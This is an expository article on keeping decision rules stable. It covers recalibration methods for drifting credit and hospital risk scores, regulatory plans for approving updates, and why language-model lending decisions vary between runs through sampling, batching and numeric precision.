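Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated probability of default is 0.50 or more. The break-even formula gives this threshold for a lender that gains as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default. After a downturn, applicants with an estimated probability of 0.20 default 30 per cent of the time.

The simplest repair is an intercept shift. It uses log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which logistic regression adds up its weights. The lender adds the same number, a, to everyone's log-odds:

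new log-odds = old log-odds + a.

It chooses a so that the predicted number of defaults among recent loans equals the actual number. If all the recent loans had a score of 0.20, the shift would be

a = log(0.30/0.70) − log(0.20/0.80) = −0.85 + 1.39 ≈ 0.54.

An old score of 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41. Adding 0.54 gives 0.13, which converts back to a probability of about 0.53. An old score of about 0.37 now becomes 0.50, so everyone with an old score between 0.37 and 0.50 moves from approval to refusal, even though the written policy still sets the limit at 0.50.

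Because the lender estimates only one number, it needs relatively little data on recent borrowers' old scores and whether they defaulted. With 1,000 recent loans at a score of 0.20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a puts the effective cut-off between 0.34 and 0.40 on the old scale. With only 100 loans, the range is 0.28 to 0.47.

An intercept shift assumes that the downturn raised everyone's log-odds equally. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, relaxes this by adding a slope, b:

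new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. Suppose 46 per cent of the lender's borrowers with an old score of 0.40 default, instead of the 53 per cent that the intercept shift implies. The line through both observations has a ≈ 0.12 and b ≈ 0.70, which puts the effective cut-off at an old score of about 0.46. The lender would therefore refuse applicants with old scores between 0.37 and 0.46 after an intercept shift, but lend to them after logistic scaling. Its statisticians decide these cases when they choose a repair, although the choice may look technical. To estimate the slope, they need outcomes for borrowers with a wide range of scores.

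Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a straight line and requires only that a higher old score never receives a lower new one. The lender sorts recent borrowers by old score and calculates the default rate at each level. Wherever the rate falls as the score rises, the lender merges the neighbouring levels and uses their average, repeating this until no falls remain. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers with old scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 default at rates of 14, 30, 28 and 46 per cent. The two middle rates are out of order, so both levels receive 29 per cent. Isotonic regression can follow an irregular pattern, but each new score depends on the borrowers at its own level, so small samples produce erratic steps.

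Full retraining replaces the model's weights. It is the only one of the four repairs that can correct the weight on a single feature, for instance if a short time in a job has become a weaker sign of trouble repaying. For this, the lender needs every borrower's features as well as the outcomes, and roughly as many cases as it used to build the original model.

| Repair | What the lender estimates | Data it needs | Effect on the ranking |
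|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | One number | Old scores and outcomes, often for a few hundred borrowers or more | None |
| Logistic scaling | Two numbers | The same, across a wide range of scores | None, if b is positive |
| Isotonic regression | A default rate for each step | Many outcomes at every level of the score | Can create ties but no reversals |
| Full retraining | All the model's weights | Full records and outcomes for a large sample | Can put anyone ahead of anyone else |

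All four depend on outcomes that arrive late. If the lender defines default as failure to repay within two years, its newest complete data cover people who borrowed two years ago, perhaps before the downturn. It could use payments missed in the first three months instead, but that would calibrate the score to a different target.

### How much scores decay in practice

Hospitals have measured this decay over long periods. They learn within weeks whether a surgical patient has died or returned, so they can check predictions much sooner than a lender can.

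Shifting the model's intercept often seems to be enough. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a register of intensive-care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 links between patients' characteristics and death differed significantly between earlier and later years. A model fitted to the early years still ranked later patients well, and its slope stayed close to 1, but it over-predicted deaths. The individual changes had partly cancelled out, leaving an error in the overall level of risk.

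Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, compared ways of updating the score across successive waves of an American survey. When the error was mainly in the overall level of predicted risk and there were few recent outcomes, shifting the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model. Routine updating could add random variation, and a more recent model was not automatically better. They recommend the simplest update that corrects the observed drift.

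The largest of these studies, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), trained three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. It used operations that the US Department of Veterans Affairs carried out in 2013 for training, then followed the models through about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. One copy of each model was left unchanged. A program monitored the other copy for worsening calibration and chose among making no change, shifting the intercept and two more flexible recalibrations. It updated the mortality model twice in ten years, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

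All three frozen models became less well calibrated and classified a smaller share of patients correctly. Updating kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore that share. It restored both calibration and the share classified correctly for the readmission model. However, the updated readmission model identified a smaller share of the patients who later returned to hospital than the original model had at the start, while the frozen copy identified a growing share.

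The cause is probably the reverse of the lender's situation. Readmissions fell from 9.3 per cent of cases in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2023, so the frozen model's predictions were increasingly too high. This put more patients above the fixed cut-off of 8.8 per cent, including more of those who would return. Recalibration lowered the predictions, and some of these patients fell back below it. A hospital that cared most about not missing anyone might have preferred the badly calibrated model, but it would have done better to recalibrate and openly lower the cut-off.

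Drift can also be sudden. Davis and colleagues mention a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose alerts rose by 43 per cent early in the coronavirus pandemic. The hospital system temporarily switched it off. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a slower case, in which researchers kept a model of kidney injury well calibrated for six years by retraining it only once and recalibrating it twice. The original version over-predicted the risk.

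A lender cannot use these results to predict how quickly its own score will lose accuracy, because a recession can within a few months change both who applies and who repays.

### Freezing the rule or updating it

If the lender freezes its score, the specification stays accurate and its cryptographic commitment still matches the rule in use, but the score becomes less accurate over time. Suppose the lender gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 100 on each default. It expected to earn 20,000 from 1,000 loans to applicants with a score of 0.40. With a true default rate of 53 per cent, it loses about 6,700 instead.

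If the lender updates the score, the predictions become accurate again, but any approval or audit now describes an earlier rule. Suppose an auditor examined 1,000 applicants from each of two groups before the update:

| Old score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | 700 | 500 |
| 0.37 to 0.50 | 100 | 250 |
| Above 0.50 | 200 | 250 |
| **Approved before the update** | **800** | **750** |
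| **Approved after the update** | **700** | **500** |

The impact ratio was 0.94 at last spring's audit. After the intercept shift it is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. The lender could truthfully publish the audit, but it would mislead anyone who applied in the autumn.

It is also unclear whether freezing or updating the score keeps the lender's promise. If the lender promised to refuse anyone who is more likely than not to default, it breaks that promise by keeping the frozen score, which approves people with a 53 per cent risk. Updating would break a promise to refuse anyone to whom a particular version of the model gives 0.50 or more. A specification should therefore state whether the cut-off applies to the lender's best estimate of the true risk or to the output of a named version.

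### Approving the method of updating

A regulator can avoid this choice by approving the update procedure along with the first version of the rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, has moved in this direction. According to *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), the agency had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval.

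Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers can submit a plan for later changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

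The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring and recruitment software. The supplier must do a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the supplier determined them by the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

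A score that staff recalibrate every quarter may not count as a system that continues to learn, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But if the first assessment planned for the recalibration, it probably still isn't a substantial modification. Under the AI Act's general definition, quoted in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a modification is substantial only if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

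Schnurr's paper, part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes cases that remain unsettled. In one, a retailer retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the personnel department uses the supplier's settings page to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This leaves the code and training data unchanged but may change the risks. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on such cases.

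For example, the supplier of a hospital's surgical risk system recalibrates its estimates under an approved plan, and its predictions for elderly patients improve. Another supplier's alarm system uses those estimates to set how closely it monitors each patient after surgery, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A lender that buys scores from a credit agency has the same problem. If the agency recalibrates, the lender refuses different people even though its cut-off stays the same.

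Suppliers have an incentive to write broad plans. Schnurr notes that they can choose how widely to define the first assessment, and Feng and colleagues expect companies to list as many possible changes as the FDA allows. A plan to "recalibrate when appropriate" specifies almost nothing. A useful plan for the lender might require it to

1. compare predicted and actual defaults every quarter, on loans it has set aside for this purpose;
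2. shift the intercept if the totals differ by more than a stated amount, and use logistic scaling only if the slope is also wrong;
3. recalculate approval rates by group before the new version goes live, and stop if the impact ratio falls below a stated level;
4. publish a dated commitment to each new version; and
5. ask for a fresh review before it retrains the model or changes its inputs.

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends a similar sequence for medical models, with triggers set in advance and simple repairs tried before complex ones. The lender could also commit to the updating program and prove that each new version came from it. Proving an intercept shift should take far less computation than proving a training run, because the calculation produces a single number from a list of scores and outcomes. The proof would not show that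 the lender had included every loan in the list.

An outside body may never see the plan, because the AI Act lets suppliers of credit scoring and recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The European Union has also postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Acceptable updates that add up to a decline

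Quality can slip even under a precise plan if each update is judged only against the previous version. In drug trials, statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the original.

Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each version the manufacturer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal met the standard, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures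 by 1.25 points.

The approval policy that compared each proposal with the latest approved version accepted about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Comparing each proposal with every previously approved version prevented almost all of this decline, and both measures ended at about 0.78.

Comparing updates only with the original version also worked in that simulation but failed when the software first improved and then fluctuated. The original had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so the policy allowed updates that lost much of the earlier improvement. Sensitivity ended at 0.749, against 0.799 under the policies that compared updates with all approved versions.

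The stricter policies slow down good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 0.753 under one of these policies and 0.790 if the regulator approved everything immediately. The stricter policies also rely on the better version staying better. In a simulation where proposals were worse on average but looked superior at certain times, the strict policy had a lower average sensitivity (0.687) than never updating the model (0.712).

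*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) acknowledges that the earlier safeguards hold only if the data follow the same distribution throughout. This is a serious limitation, because drift is the usual reason for updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

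A lender's plan needs the same protection against growing group disparities. If each update may lower the impact ratio by up to 0.02, six updates can take it from 0.90 to 0.78. A fixed minimum, such as the one in the plan's third step, prevents this.

### Recalibrating by group

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of applicants with a score of 0.20, and 15 per cent of those in group 1 default, compared with 25 per cent in group 2. The overall default rate is 20 per cent, which matches the score, so a check on the whole population would not reveal the error. The lender could correct it by shifting the intercept separately for each group, by −0.35 for group 1 and +0.29 for group 2.

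Updates fitted to the whole population don't reliably fix this. In the study of veterans, men had about ten times as many operations as women, so men's outcomes dominated each update. Davis and colleagues found that updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women. That model's accuracy also declined faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating raised it for both without closing the gap. In the readmission model, however, updating brought the difference in accuracy between the sexes back to near its original size.

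Correcting the score separately for each group requires enough data on each group and permission to use group membership. A group with a tenth as many cases has a margin of error about three times as wide. American lenders generally may not consider race or sex when they evaluate an applicant, and an employer that adjusted results by race after an audit could face the objection in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Another option may be to find the feature that the score is missing. If group 2's higher default rate comes from a larger share of self-employed people, adding a field for self-employment could correct the score for both groups.

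The EU's amendments let suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A supplier that wants to recheck for bias after the next drift may therefore have to collect the data again.

Even perfect calibration within each group usually leaves error rates unequal between groups. Suppose a score takes only two values, 0.20 and 0.60, both exactly right for both groups, and the lender refuses everyone who scores 0.60.

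| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 0.20 (approved) | 750 | 250 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.60 (refused) | 250 | 750 |
| Would default | 300 (30%) | 500 (50%) |
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Refused, of those who would repay | 100 (14%) | 300 (60%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 150 (50%) | 50 (10%) |

Among people who would repay, those in group 2 are more than four times as likely to be refused as those in group 1, even though people with the same risk get the same score.

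A short calculation shows that better calibration cannot remove the conflict. Let r be a group's default rate. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must also be r. Now suppose that defaulters have the same average score, D, in both groups, and that people who repay have the same average score, R. Then each group must satisfy

rD + (1 − r)R = r.

If the two groups have different values of r, this can hold for both only if D = 1 and R = 0, so the score must predict every outcome perfectly. With a two-valued score and one cut-off between the values, equal error rates would require equal averages, so an imperfect score cannot give the groups equal error rates.

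The lender could keep its calibrated score and treat the groups differently when deciding whom to approve. To give good borrowers in group 2 the same 14 per cent chance of refusal, it would have to approve about three-quarters of that group's applicants with a 60 per cent risk, while refusing everyone in group 1 with the same risk. Recalibration cannot determine whether that is fair, because the answer depends on who should bear the consequences of imperfect predictions.

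Drift makes recalibration harder to audit. If unemployment raises defaults more in one group than in the other, the gap in error rates can widen even if the lender recalibrates perfectly. Davis and colleagues therefore expect some gaps when groups with different outcome rates share a cut-off. An auditor who finds a wider gap should check calibration within each group before attributing the gap to the update.

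### Decisions that change the data

Recalibration runs into the selective labels problem again, because it relies on recent outcomes to show how risky people are, and the lender's own decisions affect which outcomes it sees. After the intercept shift, the lender stops lending to applicants with old scores between 0.37 and 0.50, so it learns nothing more about how people in that range repay.

Suppose the economy then recovers and applicants with an old score of 0.20 again default 20 per cent of the time. The lender sees the improvement because it still approves these people. A new intercept shift cancels the old one and moves the cut-off back to 0.50, on the assumption that the recovery also reached the people the lender had been refusing. Isotonic regression does not rely on that assumption, but the lender has no recent outcomes above 0.37 to fit it to. If the lender keeps the old estimates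 there, it will go on refusing people who may have become good risks. Isotonic regression, though more flexible, is therefore more likely to make a temporary refusal permanent.

A decision can also change the outcome. If the lender refuses an applicant, she may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, miss a payment because of the extra cost and have a worse credit record when she next applies. Her higher risk score would then be accurate, but the first refusal would have contributed to that risk.

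In medicine, a model can appear to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its warnings and prevented some of the predicted outcomes. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of death above 30 per cent, and the treatment halves the risk. Of 100 patients with a correct prediction of 40 per cent, 20 die. A routine recalibration then lowers the predicted risk for such patients to 20 per cent, so the next 100 go untreated and 40 of them die. Feng and colleagues describe a related problem with a blood test for early cancer. The result is likely to change what doctors and patients do, so it may be impossible to observe the outcome that the test was meant to predict.

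A lender can keep learning whether people below its standard repay by approving some of them at random, but a hospital cannot withhold treatment from patients it believes are dying. The hospital can instead record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened to them without it. That estimate is difficult because doctors treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even when the treatment works.

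## Fixing the behaviour of a generative model in advance

Recalibration replaces one decision rule with another on a known date. A lender that uses a generative language model can get inconsistent decisions even if it changes nothing, because the same model with the same prompt may approve an application in the morning and refuse it in the afternoon.

### From token scores to a decision

Given a prompt and an application, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities:

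P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the lender asks for A (approve) or B (refuse), all other tokens have negligible probabilities, and A's score is 0.85 higher than B's. At T = 1, A has a probability of 0.70. Halving the temperature raises this to 0.85, and doubling it lowers it to 0.60.

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, at T = 1, chooses A if the number is below 0.70. If the model writes more than one letter, the software adds each chosen token to the text and the model computes new scores from the longer text. One different word near the start can therefore lead to a different argument and decision. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different texts of 20 tokens.

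Another program reads the finished text and turns it into a decision. Its programmers have to settle what counts as approval (does "approve, subject to proof of income"?) and what happens if the text contains no decision at all. The result is a probability of approval for each application x:

p(x) = the total probability of all the texts that the program reads as approval.

A prompt is therefore an instruction that influences p(x), not a decision rule, which would assign every application one definite result. Even if the lender also fixes the weights, the temperature and the reading program, it has at most fixed p(x). If the model writes out its reasoning first, nobody can add up the probabilities of all the possible texts, so the lender has to estimate p(x) by running the model on the same application many times.

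### How often two runs disagree

If a model approves an application with probability p, the probability that one of two independent runs approves it and the other refuses it is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is 42 per cent at p = 0.7. An average over all applicants can hide a disagreement rate this high. If one applicant in ten has p = 0.7 and each of the others gets the same decision on every run, two runs disagree on only 4.2 per cent of applications on average.

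The lender could run each application 11 times and follow the majority. If a single run has a 0.7 probability of approving an application, the majority approves it 92 per cent of the time, so two separate sets of 11 runs would give different decisions about 14 per cent of the time.

| Probability of approval in one run | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of 11 disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18% | Under 0.1% |
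| 0.70 | 42% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 37% |
| 0.55 | 49.5% | 46% |

Voting barely helps applicants near p = 0.5. At p = 0.55, the lender would need about 200 runs per vote to reduce disagreement to 14 per cent. Voting also changes how many people get loans. Among 1,000 applicants with p = 0.6, one run per applicant would approve about 600, while a majority vote over 11 runs would approve about 750. The lender should therefore fix the number of votes in advance, like any other part of the rule. More votes will not correct a mistake that the model makes in most runs.

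### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting most software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is known as greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still change from run to run.

The cause is rounding. A chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they also split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on how many requests they are processing together. Another person's request, processed at the same time, can therefore change the last digits of an applicant's scores. If A and B are almost tied, the answer may switch.

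Horace He identified these changing batches as the main reason that hosted models vary, in a September 2025 post for Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *GYROval* (2026), He's company ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller demonstration, using one fixed prompt, that batching can change an answer. The output changed at the 58th token when the chip processed eight copies together, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. The demonstration does not measure how often such changes occur.

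The number format also affects the output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same chip. Between 49 and 100 per cent of outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. On one set of mathematics problems, 19 per cent of one model's final answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs. The differences between formats began where the two highest-scoring tokens were nearly tied.

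Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, also found that the effect was concentrated in close cases. In four models, rounding noticeably changed token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. The applicants most likely to be affected by rounding errors are therefore also the most likely to be affected by random sampling.

Many current models do not offer temperature zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's models rejected the temperature setting, while Gemini models accepted but ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that DeepSeek's reasoning model also ignores it.

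Where the temperature setting works, lowering it can change approval rates as well as make decisions more consistent. If a model answers with a single letter and gives each applicant in a group a 0.6 probability of approval, a lender using it would approve about 60 per cent of them at T = 1 and all of them with greedy decoding. Test results at one temperature are therefore a poor guide to approval rates at another.

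### Variation in current models

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models scored 572 CVs seven times. The shortlist changed by up to 18 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Some of this change came from ties at the cut-off, because the models scored on a coarse scale.

An auditor who compares only the totals from two runs of a model can miss changes in individual decisions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared two supposedly identical runs in which GPT-5.4 selected research records for a review. The first run kept 493 of 1,131 records and the second kept 509, but the runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3 per cent.

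Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), several models each graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 65 per cent of the students the same score every time. GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1, did so for only 13 per cent.

A few identical runs are weak evidence that a model's answer is stable. If a model changes its answer with probability c on each run, it gives n unchanged answers with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, five unchanged answers rule out only values of c above 45 per cent. A lender that wants to rule out a rate above 1 per cent needs 299 unchanged answers, and the result holds only for the application it tested.

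### The arithmetic is part of the rule

Tripathy and Buckmann read the scores of A and B directly, which removes the random draw, but the decision may still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, write the score as s_c(x), where c is everything about how the computer calculates it, including number formats, order of sums, software and chip. A change in c can reverse a decision only if it moves the score by at least the score's distance from the threshold.

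Zhang and Chu tested this on public data about income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. They varied c and kept the model, records and threshold the same. Using a language model with 4 billion parameters, they compared the decisions under each setting with those made using 64-bit arithmetic. Strict FP32, which does every calculation with 32-bit numbers, changed none of 204,204 decisions on three different graphics chips.

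TF32, a faster format that some programs use by default, rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them. It changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, but only about 22 of these changed on both. FP8, which stores numbers in 8 bits to save time and memory, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8 per cent.

The most striking result came from a second model, with 24 billion parameters, which predicted from census records whether each of 20,000 people had a job. It selected 45 per cent of them in strict FP32 and 54 per cent in FP8. The audit allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women in selection rates and in error rates. For error rates, it measured the gap separately among people with jobs and people without, and used the larger. All the 16-bit and 8-bit results in the table come from vLLM, a program for running language models.

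| Setting | Share selected | Gap in selection rates, in points | Gap in error rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 44.7% | 5.67 | 5.15 |
| BF16 | 46.1% | 5.16 | 4.64 |
| FP8 | 54.4% | 4.17 | 3.94 |
| FP8, cut-off moved to select as many people as strict FP32 | 44.7% | 5.41 | 4.81 |

The model failed both tests under strict FP32 and passed both under FP8, but Zhang and Chu warn against concluding that FP8 is fairer. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two FP32 gaps were 4.3 to 7.0 points and 3.3 to 7.0 points. Both include the 5-point limit, so a different sample of people could have changed the result even at the same numerical precision. FP8's lower gap in selection rates was too large to be due to chance, but most of it came from selecting more people. With the cut-off moved to select the same number as under FP32, the model failed the selection-rate test again.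 The change in error rates was never clearly distinguishable from zero.

Ordinary changes of precision had much less effect. TF32 reversed no verdict in any of the tests Zhang and Chu planned. When they weighted the census sample to represent the population, TF32 moved one gap from 4.999 points to just over the limit. No setting changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. Retraining a small network from a new random starting point had a larger effect, changing 6 of 60 verdicts.

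FP8 gave exactly the same scores when Zhang and Chu ran it again, so it was a second fixed decision rule under the same model name. A lender that publishes a commitment to its weights should therefore also commit to the number format, software and type of chip. Otherwise it could try several settings and keep the one that passes its audit.

Strict arithmetic is affordable when the answer is one token. For the 24-billion-parameter model, strict FP32 took 22.5 times as much chip time as BF16. At the rental price Zhang and Chu quote, that comes to about $400 per million decisions. A model that writes pages of reasoning before each decision would cost far more to run.

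### Pinned versions, seeds and deterministic kernels

The simplest precaution is to request a named version of the model instead of the latest one. Even then, the provider may change how it runs that version. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), language models chose how much to invest in identical cases on two occasions five weeks apart. The standard deviation of a Claude model's amounts rose from 38,000 to 65,000 euros, although the sampling settings were the same. The model also sped up abruptly during the second session, taking 48 minutes for five repetitions and 18 for the next twenty. A lender that rents a model cannot see what happened in such a case, but it can control the software and the chips by running its own copy.

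Reusing a recorded seed repeats the random draws, but it reproduces a decision only if the token probabilities are also the same. For example, a draw of 0.6999 gives A if the probability of A is 0.70, but B if rounding has lowered that probability to 0.6998. The lender therefore also needs deterministic kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, and deterministic ones add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's runs gave the same answer.

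LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely available deterministic mode for running language models. In 50 trials, ordinary software produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. Runs in this mode took about 34 per cent longer on average. The software can also reproduce random sampling at any temperature. It computes a number for each token from the seed, adds it to that token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so each token keeps its proper probability of being chosen. At the time, this did not work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

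*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mentions an approach called LLM-42 that uses less computation. It generates text quickly and, only for requests that need a repeatable answer, checks the text and redoes any part that fails.

Repeatable decisions can still be arbitrary. If each application has its own seed, two identical applicants with p = 0.7 have a 42 per cent chance of getting different decisions, even though a court can reproduce both. If everybody has the same seed, the two applicants get the same decision, but both might have been refused with another seed.

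### Restricted formats and rule-based layers

A lender can restrict the model's output to A or B, or to a form with fixed fields. This prevents answers that the reading program can't interpret, and a one-letter answer has no early words that could change the rest of the text. But the restriction does not make the choice between A and B any more certain, and a coarse format can even add instability, as the tied CV scores showed.

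A rule-based layer goes further by using ordinary code to check the model's proposed action or compute the action itself. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tests the idea on investment advice. In one scenario, a customer with 900 dollars to invest pays a fee of 2.50 for each order of up to 1,000 dollars, so splitting the money into two orders of 450 doubles the fee for no benefit. Code can catch that mistake every time by calculating the fee both ways.

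Barbieri and colleagues gave 24 difficult scenarios of this kind to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times each. The models met all the constraints in 60 and 53 per cent of runs, respectively. Writing the rules into the prompt made little difference (58 and 57 per cent). When code did the fee arithmetic and supplied the results, the models met all the constraints in 100 and 99 per cent of runs. A lender whose policy limits repayments to a quarter of income should also calculate the ratio in code, even if a prompt could explain the limit clearly.

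Checking with a second language model is less satisfactory. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models check repeatedly whether generated personnel documents followed their instructions. The verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but for tasks such as counting words, the stated reasons agreed as little as 19 per cent of the time. Shergadwala recommends using code for every check that code can perform.

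The layer can also make the decision itself. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system for advising students in which code chooses the action from recorded data. The design guarantees that the same data always produce the same action, so no experiment is needed to establish this. Similarly, a lender could use a language model to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents and let a published formula decide. The formula would be a decision rule like any other, but the applicant could still get different results if the model read the same payslip differently a second time. She could, however, check an income figure much more easily than a judgement about her creditworthiness.

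Rule-based layers work only where somebody can write the rule. If an application satisfies every written limit and the lender wants the model to judge the rest, both approval and refusal may pass the check.

### Probabilities instead of labels

The remaining option is to report p(x) itself and apply a threshold to it. Some products, which their makers call decision models, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They vary much less between runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports sending 50 questions twice to five such models. Four gave the same choice both times for every question, and the fifth did so for 96 per cent of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one of these models, Jev, judged the same answers five times. About 3 per cent of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability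 between 0.4 and 0.6.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether probabilities also make decisions more consistent when people describe the same facts differently. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 real complaints by American consumers about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, with instructions to preserve every fact. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Jev gave a probability for each option.

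Jev's graded scores varied less between styles than its single most likely answers did. But people receive decisions rather than scores, so Priest set a threshold at which Jev awarded payments as often as GPT-4o-mini. Two versions of the same complaint then got different payment decisions 3.3 per cent of the time with Jev and 3.8 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the three options gave a rate of 3.2 per cent.

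Jev did clearly better than GPT-5-mini, at 2.6 against 6.3 per cent. Priest attributes this to a difference between the two systems, not to the use of probabilities. Using probabilities had only a weak effect because a threshold of 0.50 still separates two wordings that give probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51.

Complaints written in a style that suggested more education or a higher social position also did slightly but systematically better, though every gap in payment rates was below half a percentage point. Rewriting all complaints in one plain style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap in the choice of remedy by an estimated 94 per cent, but it did not make individual decisions detectably more stable, and it reversed two of Jev's gaps.

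Some of the rewrites may have altered the facts. Two other language models, asked to look for such errors, flagged 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of the rewrites as materially changed. Removing the flagged versions left most of the disagreement. The two GPT models are also old and small, so the exact rates may not apply to current models, but the problem with thresholds applies to any model.

Probabilities are still useful because they identify borderline cases. A lender that receives p, rather than only the letter B, can tell 0.49 from 0.01 and send every applicant between 0.3 and 0.7 to a loan officer. Priest found no sign that referring the most uncertain fifth of complaints would affect some styles more than others, but he notes that this does not rule out such an effect.

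### Whether non-deterministic code can be law

Legal scholars have long used the phrase "code is law" for the idea that software regulates behaviour much as legislation does. A government that controls the code can control conduct, because the program applies the same if-then rules to everyone. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* that this comparison does not hold for machine learning.

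A process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory can also describe the outcomes. Training a credit model on random samples of past loans is stochastic. Repeating the training produces a range of possible scores for each applicant, and the ranges for two applicants may overlap, so some of the resulting models treat them alike and others do not. Software and hardware add variation that follows no known probabilities, for instance when a program selects the fastest way to run on a particular machine.

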